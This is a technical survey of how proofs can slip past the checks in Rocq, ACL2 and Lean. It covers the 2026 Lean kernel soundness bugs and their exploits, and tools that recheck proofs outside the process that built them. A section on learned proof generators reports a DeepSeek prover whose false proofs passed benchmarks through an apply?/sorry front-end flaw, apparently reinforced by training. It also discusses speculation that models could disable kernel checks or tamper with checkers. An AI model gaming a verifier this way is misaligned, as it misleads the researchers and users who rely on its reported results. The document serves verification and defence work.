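*Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (Boulier, 2019) added commands for these settings, such as `Unset Guard Checking`. They resemble Lean's option for skipping the kernel, but Rocq records the settings with each definition, so turning a check back on later in the file doesn't hide the definitions accepted while it was off. `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's axiom report, lists those definitions alongside declared axioms and unfinished proofs. ANSSI notes that Rocq can still compute with these definitions, unlike with real axioms. ANSSI's rules forbid developers to turn off any of the three checks.

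A participant in the forum thread warned that `Print Assumptions` "can get confused in presence of modules" and recommended the separate checker instead.

### What Rocq's separate checker covers

When Rocq compiles a proof file, it writes the results to a `.vo` file. It trusts these files completely when it loads them later, so someone could replace a library with a forged one. The separate program `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`) type-checks the `.vo` files again, along with every library they depend on. It never loads plugins, so a plugin that put an ill-typed theorem into the environment can't interfere with the check. The theorem ends up in the `.vo` file, and `rocqchk` should reject it.

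With the option `-o`, the checker also prints a summary of the assumptions it found. In the Rocq 9.0 source code, this summary has separate headings for definitions that rely on a switched-off universe or guard check and for types "whose positivity is assumed". A plugin could try to hide such a definition by changing its stored settings, but the checker would then presumably apply the check that the author had turned off, and the definition would fail.

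The checker checks only names, types and definitions. Rocq's manual gives the example of a library that binds the short name `False` to the proposition `True`, so that a file could appear to prove `False`. The checker guarantees only that nobody has proved the proposition whose full name is `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`.

Users can also weaken the check. The option `-norec` checks a library without its dependencies, and `-admit` skips libraries that the user says are already checked. According to the manual, an attacker could replace a library after one run has checked it and before the next run accepts it. ANSSI bans `-norec` and tells evaluators to read the output to confirm that the checker covered the main theorems. If the checker never finishes on a project, the developers are not allowed to use plugins from outside the standard library, presumably because nothing else would catch a bad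 one.

Rocq's `-vos` option compiles a file's statements and skips most of its proofs, so that people can work on later files sooner. A second option, `-vok`, checks the proofs and creates an empty file if they pass. Any program can create an empty file, so the file can signal success to build tools but isn't evidence of a proof. According to the manual, users should produce standard `.vo` files at the end.

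### ACL2: declare the tag first

ACL2 is a theorem prover written largely in its own dialect of Lisp, and companies use it to verify processor designs. It has no small kernel and keeps no proof terms, so a reader can't send a finished proof to a separate checker. When ACL2 successfully processes a proof file, called a *book*, it writes a *certificate*, and other books can then use the results without repeating the proofs.

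Some books need raw Lisp, the unrestricted language underneath ACL2. ACL2's *include-raw* gives speed and connections to external programs as reasons for using it. ACL2's *hacking-xdoc.lisp* warns that raw Lisp can also load arbitrary code, "perhaps even overwriting definitions of ACL2 system functions".

Before a book can use raw Lisp, it must declare a *trust tag*, a name used to assign responsibility for the unsafe code. ACL2's *DEFTTAG* calls this "attribution (or blame!)". Without an active tag, ACL2 will not run raw Lisp or call the operating system. The book's certificate lists its own tags and those of every book it includes, directly or indirectly, even if a book is included only temporarily to help with proofs.

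By default, ACL2 also refuses to certify a book that has trust tags, skipped proofs or added axioms. According to ACL2's *Custom-certify-book-commands*, a user can allow each of these with an option, and ACL2 then records in the certificate that the book is less trustworthy. Anyone who later includes the book may see a warning, or can set ACL2 to reject such books.

A tag shows that unsafe code was present but not what the code did. An older edition of ACL2's *DEFTTAG* tells users that when they include a tagged book, they are trusting everything that ran within the tag's scope. Once raw Lisp is running, it could replace the functions that write certificates to remove its own tag from the record. The reader is protected because the author must declare the tag, and whoever certifies the book must permit it, before the unsafe code can run. Isabelle requires no such permission for an ML block,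 nor does Rocq for a plugin. If a reader certifies the books again with ACL2's default settings, a tagged book will fail, whatever its old certificate records.

The table lists the main shortcuts in the three systems.

| Shortcut | Does the system record it? | Where the record appears | Could host code erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle: oracle or `sorry` | Yes | In the theorem's derivation, through `thm_oracles` | Only with Poly/ML's hidden modules |
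| Isabelle: added axiom | Yes | In the theory's axioms and recorded proofs, but not in `thm_oracles` | Only with Poly/ML's hidden modules |
| Isabelle: circular definition with `unchecked` | Only as an ordinary definition | Among the theory's axioms | Only with Poly/ML's hidden modules |
| Isabelle: theorem forged in memory | No | Nowhere, though the source may import `ML_Bootstrap` | There is no record to erase |
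| Rocq: axiom or unfinished proof | Yes | `Print Assumptions` and `rocqchk -o` | A plugin could, but `rocqchk` would find no proof |
| Rocq: kernel check turned off | Yes | `Print Assumptions` and `rocqchk -o` | A plugin could, but `rocqchk` should then reject the definition |
| Rocq: theorem altered by a plugin | No | Nowhere, but `rocqchk` should reject an ill-typed result | There is no record to erase |
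| ACL2: skipped proof or added axiom | Yes | The book's certificate | Only raw Lisp, which needs a trust tag |
| ACL2: raw Lisp | The tag, but not what the code does | Certificates of the book and of all books that include it | Yes, once someone has permitted the tag |

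## Malformed input that only a metaprogram can give the kernel

If a theorem entered Lean's table without a check, sending it through the kernel will expose it. That doesn't help when the kernel itself gives the wrong answer, and in 2026 people found a series of ways to make this happen.

In January, James Hanson gave the kernel a number that was corrupt in memory. Most of the flaws that became known in July and August instead involved undamaged data that described an ill-typed declaration. The elaborator would have rejected such a declaration, but the kernel accepted it because it lacked a check. By the definition used earlier, Hanson's example is a bypass, while the ill-typed declarations exploited kernel errors. The two kinds need different defences because writing a proof out as text removes a corrupt number but preserves an ill-typed declaration.

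### A number that failed two opposite comparisons

The kernel's built-in arithmetic assumes that every number it receives has the memory layout of a Lean natural number. Hanson used an unsafe cast, Lean's counterpart to OCaml's `Obj.magic`, to create a value with the type of a natural number but the wrong contents. A short metaprogram put the value into a definition and submitted the definition through `addDecl`, with the kernel's type checking on.

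The file then compared the value with an ordinary large number, N. The tactic `decide` proved both that the value is not at most N and that it is not greater than N. No natural number satisfies both statements, so Hanson had a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom report listed only the standard axiom `propext`.

The trick needed the metaprogram because, according to Henrik Böving, the malformed value would otherwise never have reached `decide`. When a participant called GasStationManager replaced the metaprogram with a normal definition, `decide` failed.

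Hanson's file passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem. Both tools recheck the stored proof, but they load it from an `.olean` file. That format can represent the malformed value exactly, so the kernel received the same bad number.

`comparator` rejected the file because it first writes the proof out as text and then reads the text back in. The malformed value came out as the digits of an ordinary positive number, and the parser built a normal number from them. One of the two comparisons was now false, and the proof no longer type-checked. When someone asked whether the original proof was valid, Hanson answered that it was valid "in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon". (MissingNo. is a glitch that appears as a creature in early Pokémon games.)

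GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool was already meant to reject files with unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after replaying the file, and the replay left them out. It now checks before the replay. This fix does not change Lean, and it detects the unsafe definition rather than the corrupt number.

GasStationManager also thought the kernel was partly at fault, and argued that any special code it uses for natural numbers should be robust, or else Lean should leave such calculations to `native_decide`. Hanson replied with a variant that worked against `native_decide` too, although the axiom report then listed the axioms for trusting the compiler.

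Böving called the natural numbers "a red herring". Someone could craft an `.olean` file in which expressions point to memory they shouldn't, and nobody can expect the kernel to check every pointer it follows. He concluded that the only consistent defence is not to load `.olean` files from untrusted authors. He also suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq, whose kernel also relies on its input being built in the normal way.

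The kernel also makes an assumption about *hash codes*, short numbers that each Lean expression carries and that are calculated from its contents. The kernel uses them to speed up comparisons, since expressions with different hash codes must differ. Böving was "almost willing to bet" that somebody could do something strange with a forged hash code. The exploits that followed in the summer instead used expressions chosen because their genuine hash codes coincided.

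Few people had money at stake in January. Hanson thought the trick could in principle have claimed bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers rewards for Lean proofs. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, said it used play money because he was not confident the checking was robust.

### Faults in compiled code and the runtime

Lean's own compiled code can also mishandle memory, even when the proof file contains no unsafe cast. The string-slicing flaw that Trail of Bits reported in September 2026 combined a memory-safety problem with the mismatch between compiled code and logical definition described earlier. The company found it while testing a new code review procedure with GPT-5.6.

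A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it about three hours after the report. Another developer corrected the mismatch five days later. The flaw affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, and 4.34.0-rc1 includes the patch.

The company's "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem used only the mismatch, so it gave the kernel a false axiom but no malformed data. Text export wouldn't remove that axiom, but the axiom report shows it.

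A fault fixed in August could damage the kernel's memory while it was checking a proof. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory once nothing uses it. The counter has 32 bits, and if it overflowed, Lean could free an object that was still in use. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), this could happen in the official kernel on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could extend it into a proof of `False`. Text export would probably not have helped, since the damage occurs after the kernel has read the proof. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as Chris Bailey's nanoda, which is written in Rust, were unaffected.

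Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed the counter. It also required a newer version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. The official portable Linux builds had been using one of those older versions. The kernel now also rejects any number larger than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit.

Developers later added a way to catch memory corruption in general. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a variant of the official kernel, included with version 4.35.0, that manages memory more strictly. If memory becomes corrupt, this variant should stop with an error, whereas the normal kernel might silently give a wrong answer.

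### A temporary assumption that stayed in the cache

The summer's first kernel error involved temporary variables. To prove "if P, then Q", a proof assistant introduces a variable that stands for a proof of P, uses it to prove Q, and then discards it. A finished declaration must not contain a leftover variable, or it would rely on an unproved assumption.

Lean's kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* declarations, which are constants whose values the kernel checks but never unfolds in later proofs. OSV's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, explains how a metaprogram could exploit the gap. The metaprogram first got the kernel to create a temporary variable of type `False`. The kernel cached the variable's type and kept it cached after the variable went out of scope. The metaprogram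 then submitted an opaque declaration with the leftover variable as its value. Because the kernel found the type in its cache, it skipped the code that would have detected the problem.

Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack needed a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel because it depended on what was already in that process's cache. `comparator` was not affected. The Lean Language Reference dates the fix to 22 July, in version 4.32.1, but OSV lists every version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable.

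### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

Kumar is one of the developers of Candle, the verified version of HOL Light. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay in which two authors bet on whether a false Lean proof will soon fool experts, Kumar published the file "cheekily" as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. The essay also reports that human reviewers and the AI model Claude could tell that the proof was a cheat.

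On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel checks *nested* inductive types, where the new type occurs inside an existing one. For example, if a file defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, "tree" occurs inside "list". To check the definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, roughly a copy of "list" just for trees, and checks that.

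This is safe only if the copy contains everything that needs checking. Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which doesn't appear in any of the data they store. For example, a type of measurements might take a unit as a parameter but store only a number. When the kernel made its copy of such a type, whatever the file had supplied for the phantom parameter disappeared, so the kernel never type-checked it.

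Kumar's file used this gap to hide an ill-typed *projection*, an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the x-coordinate of a point. The file applied a projection meant for one structure to a value of an unrelated structure, which let it derive `False` without any axioms. It also contained expressions padded so that their hash codes matched, which got around the kernel's caching.

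Lean's elaborator checks phantom parameters, so a metaprogram had to submit the faulty type directly to the kernel. Thomas, who co-wrote the essay and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematics library, found that the type fails immediately when written as ordinary source code. Lean's editor also gives an error when a user tries to inspect it. To test a suspicious proof, Thomas suggests automatically turning every declaration back into source code and looking at the ones that fail.

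The flaw was in the declaration itself and remained when the declaration was written out as text, so the metaprogram did not need to share a process with the kernel that did the final check. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even with `comparator`.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a message to a mailing list for security researchers, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. The axiom report was empty, and `leanchecker`, the recheck program that comes with Lean, accepted the proof too.

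Brossard was also concerned about security certification. The strictest levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, require formal evidence that a design is correct. Brossard argued that if a developer had used Lean to produce that evidence, nobody could rely on it until the proofs had been rechecked with a corrected kernel.

### The second bug in nanoda

The Collatz file also passed nanoda, even though nanoda shares no code with the official kernel. Brossard concluded that an independent recheck was not enough to protect against this flaw. De Moura explains that the file exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check the phantom parameter. Nanoda did check it, but an older version did not verify which structure a projection was for, so it accepted the hidden expression.

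Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. The current version of nanoda therefore rejected the Collatz file, and only people with a version about a week old were exposed. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed a separate bug in each program, but users have to keep both programs up to date.

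It isn't clear how one file came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, which would explain why several people found them at about the same time. If the model had seen the report, the attack would have required less skill than it seems to. That would also mean that publishing a bug in one checker can help an attacker against users who haven't updated.

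A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code. Carneiro is proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura writes that trying to finish that part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

### CVE-2026-72844

When Brossard wrote to the mailing list on 2 August, the bug had no CVE number, which security teams use to track a known vulnerability. Brossard complained that the Lean project had no published security policy and no private channel on GitHub for reporting vulnerabilities. The bug got its number later that month in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, which rates the bug 6.8 out of 10. An attacker could use it to "prove" any statement, including a false one, but would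 first have to get someone to build a malicious project or import a malicious library.

The entry lists versions before 4.32.2 as vulnerable. Version 4.33.0-rc1, a preview of the next release, is also vulnerable, even though its number is higher than that of the fixed release.

VulnCheck and Lean's developers describe the cause differently. VulnCheck's title gives the mismatched projection as the cause, and the entry says that the official kernel did not verify projections properly. De Moura attributes that fault to the old nanoda. *Test "nested-unused-param"* from Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many Lean checkers on the same files, supports de Moura. It calls the projection "merely the payload" and tests only whether a checker examines the phantom parameter. The fix also supports his account, because making the kernel type-check the parameter was enough to stop the exploit.

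Arthur Adjedj raised a related case that the first fix did not cover. As far as anyone knows, it could not be used to prove `False`, and the Arena does not count either answer as wrong. Version 4.33.1 rules it out anyway.

### Six more fixes with OpenAI's help

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to help Lean's developers look for other mistakes in the kernel. De Moura lists six resulting fixes. All six problems could be reached only through metaprogramming, and nanoda caught every one.

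The developers released the fixes in Lean 4.33.0 on 10 August. Several concern *universe levels*, which Lean, like Rocq, uses to prevent paradoxes. The lowest level is `Prop`, the type of all statements, and the kernel applies special rules to it. The Lean Language Reference gives a verdict on each fix:

| What the kernel got wrong or left unchecked | Soundness bug? | Did it affect `comparator`? |
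|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in some further places | Possibly | No |
| Whether recursive definitions use the same level parameters | Not as far as anyone knows, since only definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe` were affected | Not stated |
| A fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| Level expressions that can turn out to mean `Prop` | Yes | Yes |
| Level expressions in inductive types that had not been fully simplified | No | Not stated |
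| User-chosen names that clash with names the kernel generates for nested types | Yes | No |

An attacker could get past `comparator` only by using the bug about `Prop`, and only if `comparator` ran without a second checker such as nanoda. The public `comparator` website began running nanoda by default around this time.

### Two bugs about equality and propositions

The August release, 4.33.1, fixed two further soundness bugs, and OpenAI's internal models produced exploits for both. Each exploit survived export.

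One bug was in the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. To save time, it grouped expressions it had found equal, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them.

That is a problem only because the kernel's test sometimes fails on expressions that are equal. The kernel's answer therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. It could reject "a equals c" when it compared a and c directly, but accept it after the other two comparisons.

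When the kernel generates the recursor for an inductive type, it works out the recursor's type and computation rules in separate passes, which an attacker could exploit. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a file with hash codes chosen to make a comparison succeed in the first pass and fail in the second. The recursor's type then included an induction hypothesis that its computation rule left out, and the mismatch led to a proof of `False`.

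Replaying the file in the official kernel could not expose the bug, because the kernel generated the same faulty recursor again. The Arena found the bug in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. Nanoda, which constructs recursors its own way, rejected the file in 12 milliseconds. Selsam had reported the bug using OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. Nanoda caught both, as did a new tool by Breitner that models Lean's inductive types. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has compared and checks each recursor after generating it.

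The second August bug was in the test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, if one proof contained the number 0 and another proof of the same statement contained 1, Lean would have to accept that 0 = 1.

The kernel therefore tested whether a type was a proposition before allowing a field to be extracted from a value of that type. It could not complete the test for some expressions because it could not simplify them any further. It should have rejected these as ill-typed, but it concluded that they were not propositions and allowed the extraction. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* describes a variant that uses no projection and ends with a value of the empty type, which by definition has no values. The same fix blocks both versions, but the developers had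 to apply it twice because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty test.

Both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the false proof, so comparing their results would not have revealed the bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have it, although lean4lean had shared the phantom-parameter bug a few weeks earlier.

On 24 August, De Moura published a second postmortem, about the hunt for kernel bugs. By October, Adjedj was working through a plan to renovate the official kernel. Breitner was reviewing the changes and making the same ones in a separate kernel that has a machine-checked proof of consistency, to make sure the renovation did not introduce new holes.

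## What learned proof generators have been seen to do

A *learned proof generator* is an AI model trained or prompted to write formal proofs. In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs in Lean's kernel by asking AI models to look for them. When asked only for a proof, models have also produced false proofs that passed the checks in use, but nearly all documented cases involve one family of models and one tactic, `apply?`. There is no documented case of a model getting a false proof accepted by writing a metaprogram or turning off a check when it was supposed to be writing an honest proof.

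### The small model that solved too much

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two models for writing Lean proofs, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems translated into Lean. The small model solved 13 that the large one missed.

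With 1,024 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, the small model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly and 11 when it first reasoned in words. On the other benchmarks, written reasoning helped it. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model's proofs often used two items from Lean's library, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, while the large model's proofs did not. They presented this as a skill that the small model had discovered through training.

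Both proofs that DeepSeek printed as examples were wrong. A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Lean forum discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) that both relied on `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. Other participants found a third false proof among the 439 solutions that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, an easier benchmark. The result was supposed to follow from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the proof left the inequality itself to `apply?`.

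The damage to DeepSeek's main results was small. The other 438 miniF2F solutions passed SafeVerify. George Tsoukalas, who handles submissions to the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran the same tool on the large model's 49 solutions, and all of them passed. (Two had benefited from mistakes in the benchmark's formal statements, so the corrected total was 47.)

DeepSeek later revised the paper to say that the small model had used a bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and that the large model had not. GasStationManager noticed that the false miniF2F proof had also disappeared from the published solutions, and that a score credited to the large model had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. These changes are only weak evidence that the large model wrote the false proof, because DeepSeek had collected those results throughout training, when a smaller model was also writing proofs.

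### How Lean came to report nothing

When `apply?` can't finish a proof, it prints partial suggestions and fills the gap with a `sorry`, so that someone still working on the proof doesn't see an error. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, this was a *synthetic* `sorry`, the kind Lean inserts after an error. Lean hides later messages that mention a synthetic `sorry`, because the original error should already be on the screen. Zhu found that `apply?` broke this convention by inserting one without first reporting an error.

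This alone would not have fooled anyone, since Lean would still have warned that the theorem used `sorry`. But `Cardinal.toNat` brought in a universe level that the theorem's statement did not mention, which Lean doesn't allow, so Lean stopped processing the theorem. Lean hid the resulting error message because it contained the synthetic `sorry`. It also never reached the later step that adds the theorem to the environment and warns about `sorry`. The user therefore saw no error or warning, even though Lean had not recorded the theorem.

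The fault was therefore in Lean's front end, the part that processes the text and reports problems. The model's files contained ordinary tactics and did not edit the environment or change how the kernel works.

Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that its checking script relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new prover's script probably did too. Such a script accepts a proof when Lean reports no problem. Printing the theorem in Lean would have exposed the problem. Lean 4.13 fixed the version of the flaw that DeepSeek's model had used, and 4.20 fixed a variant that Zhu found afterwards.

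Participants disagreed about whether the model had exploited a bug or hit it by accident. Zhu first thought that `apply?` and the universe problem had coincided by chance, but changed his mind because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". A false proof passed only if it combined `apply?` with the universe problem, so the model would probably use the combination often if training had rewarded it.

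The model may have used the trick without distinguishing it from a valid step. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Jason Rute remarked that nobody on the forum had seen the model's reasoning, where the step might have looked legitimate. The small model wrote the PutnamBench proofs in the mode that skips reasoning, so there may be little of it to see for those proofs.

### An audit of three provers

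In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang checked how much such proofs can inflate a benchmark score. They were testing a search method on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, using miniF2F, PutnamBench and two sets of physics problems, all with Lean 4.15.

The baseline was *whole-proof sampling*, in which a model writes a fixed number of complete proofs independently. In the *tree search*, the model proposes steps in plain English and scores them, then writes complete proofs based on them. The share of those proofs that compile helps determine which steps the search explores next.

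Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled, compiled it again, and discarded the proof if the output listed `sorryAx`. If a discarded proof also contained one of the constructions known from DeepSeek's case, they deleted that construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

All the proofs they removed came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, which had 659 problems by then:

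| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Raising the number of whole-proof attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was one.

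One of the removed proofs concerns the claim that a power tower of n twos and a power tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. The proof has a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, like a normal induction, but the inductive step tries several tactics in turn and falls back on `apply?` when the others fail.

Tree search produced more of these proofs, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search method. The results at 128 attempts support their caution. The audit removed 44 percent of the apparent solutions from whole-proof sampling and 43 percent of those from tree search, so the search seems to have increased true and false successes alike. At 32 attempts it removed 31 and 41 percent, but those figures come from a single run and small numbers. Vamshi and Yang do think search could multiply false proofs from a model that already tends to write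 them.

They treat the flaw as the one from 2025, but it had probably changed. In Lean 4.9, the false theorem never entered the environment, so `#print axioms` would have given an error. Kim Morrison's tests in Zhu's thread showed that Lean 4.15 adds the theorem and warns about the `sorry`. That matches the audit, where the axiom reports worked and listed `sorryAx`. If the flaw had changed this way, these were unfinished proofs rather than bypasses, and the software that counted successes failed to catch them, apparently because it searched the source text for the word `sorry`.

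The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover or Kimina-Prover. But axiom reports miss unchecked declarations, so this is only weak evidence that neither model used a metaprogram or turned off kernel checking.

### How a pass/fail reward can reinforce an accident

Ren and colleagues trained their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem, and each proof earned 1 if the checking software accepted it and 0 otherwise. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compared each proof's reward with those of the other 31.

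In its standard form, this method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If k of the 32 proofs pass, each passing proof gets a weight of √((32 − k)/k). This weight is 1 when half pass and √31, or about 5.6, when only one passes. When none pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

Suppose a theorem is too hard for the model, and one of its 32 attempts happens to combine `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`. The checker accepts that attempt and rejects the other 31. Training then strongly reinforces everything in the accepted proof, including the combination that hid the error. The model doesn't need to understand Lean's error messages for this to happen. It only has to write the combination once, and training has no valid proof to reinforce instead.

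DeepSeek restricted this stage to problems that the model could already sometimes solve, which should reduce the risk. But if the same checker decided what counted as solved, a false proof could have qualified a problem for training. An earlier stage had a similar weakness, because DeepSeek collected attempts at unsolved problems that Lean appeared to accept and trained the next model on them. The published description doesn't show at which stage the small model learned the behavior.

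A similar effect appeared in *Kevin* (2025), where a small model that was supposed to write fast programs for graphics processors often copied the reference program instead. When it could not write correct code, the copies were likely the only attempts that earned a reward, and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group reinforced them disproportionately. A larger model still left the hard part undone in various ways until the developers gave such answers a reward of zero. This is only an analogy, but it may help explain why DeepSeek's small model relied on the trick and its large one apparently did not.

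A pass/fail reward also gives no sign that anything has gone wrong, because a false success looks like progress. GasStationManager suggested adding statements known to be false to the training problems, so that a "proof" of one would reveal a fault in the checker. Rute doubted that this would work well, since a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement as it would a plausible one. GasStationManager also warned that if developers discard each model that "proves" a planted statement, they may end up with models that avoid doing so but still exploit the checker elsewhere.

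Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, conclude from the DeepSeek case that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The way reinforcement learning works makes that plausible for loopholes a model is likely to hit by chance. But one flaw can't establish it for every loophole, and a metaprogram that edits the environment correctly is much harder to write by accident than a call to `apply?`.

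### Metaprograms and disabled checks

Research papers and forum discussions from 2025 and 2026 document no case in which a model, asked for an honest proof, got a false one accepted through a metaprogram or a disabled check. This finding doesn't cover system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models. The AI-assisted Collatz "disproof" comes closest because it needed a metaprogram, but Kumar seems to have published it as a provocation, so it doesn't show what a model does when someone wants a real proof.

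GasStationManager found `native_decide`, a shortcut that the axiom report shows, in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions. In the one solution examined more closely, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set.

A little direct evidence also suggests that such attempts are uncommon. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay about AI and formal proof, checks AI-written Lean files by hand for custom elaborators and had not yet seen a model try to cheat with one. That is one person's experience, and most AI-written Lean code gets less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, almost half of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on many of them, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

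Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, predicted that a model might learn to disable the kernel check during training. After learning that a proof got through the tactics but failed in the kernel, the model would turn off the check so that the proof passes. Rute added that this might happen so rarely that nobody would notice, and offered the prediction as a reason to build a checker that is fast enough for training. The post also lists known ways to fool Lean, including `debug.skipKernelTC` and metaprograms that add false theorems, but doesn't name a model that had used either.

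The prediction is plausible, but the reward for this behaviour might be small. With the kernel off, the elaborator still rejects most bad proofs, so the option helps only when a proof fails in the kernel alone. A time limit could provide a stronger incentive. The option makes some slow proofs finish at once, as with RexWang's proof about squares, so a training system that stopped slow proofs could reward a model for using the option on correct ones. The model might then keep the option in its files, and it would also let through proofs the kernel would have rejected.

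Forum participants similarly argued in May 2025 about whether a model might run operating-system commands from a Lean file to tamper with its checker. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data would contain no examples. Alex Meiburg replied that a large language model has certainly seen Lean code that talks to the operating system, and that it might first learn to call Python for a difficult calculation and only later use the same access to change a test. Zhu accepted the criticism. Meiburg still didn't think the possibility was worth worrying about until someone had seen a model make such a call even once.

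### Finding gaps on request

Models have a much clearer record of finding gaps when someone asks them to. As early as May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both picked out the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof when GasStationManager showed it to them without giving them access to Lean. They were not reliable judges, though, because both also rejected a valid proof whose compressed tactics they could not follow.

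By 2026, people were using models on the kernels themselves. In March, Tristan Stérin tried Claude Opus 4.6 on the kernels of Rocq and Lean. That summer's discoveries in Lean's kernel are better documented than his attempt. It is unclear from the Lean Language Reference how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to Hulin's discovery, but an OpenAI agent wrote the exploits for the comparison cache.

In each of these cases, a person told the model to look for a flaw, so the results show that models can find one when asked, but not that they tend to do so unprompted. A list of successes also doesn't show how often models search and find nothing. The ability still matters for training, because a model that can construct a kernel exploit on request could also produce one while trying to earn a reward, and a checker with the same flaw would accept it.

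## Checking the proof again outside the process that built it

Code in a proof file can change anything in the process that runs it, including the proof checker. Lean's developers and users have therefore built a series of tools that recheck the proof outside that process. Each tool relies on less of what the file's code left behind than the one before.

Sonny's file, which turns the kernel off and deduces 2 + 2 = 5 from an unchecked proof of `False`, is a good example to run through these tools. A slightly craftier author could split it into two files: `Tools`, which contains the unchecked proof of `False`, and `Result`, which imports `Tools` and derives 2 + 2 = 5 in ordinary steps that the kernel checks. Both files would still build, and the axiom report would still be empty.

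### Replay

*Replay* means sending stored declarations through the kernel again, without running the file's metaprograms. Kim Morrison's lean4checker does this in a new process, using the `.olean` files that Lean wrote during the build. The tool has come with Lean since version 4.28 as `leanchecker`, according to *lean4checker is now built into Lean*, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

The replay doesn't rerun the author's code, so any option that code turned on or command it redefined has no effect. The kernel checks the record for `False` and rejects it because the stored proof doesn't prove `False`. Sonny's one-file version failed at this point.

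A constructor enters the environment as part of an inductive type, so the first version of Lean4checker had nothing separate to send to the kernel and missed false constructors. According to Lean's API documentation, replay now sends the inductive types first and then looks for each stored constructor and recursor in the rebuilt environment, where a false constructor has no match.

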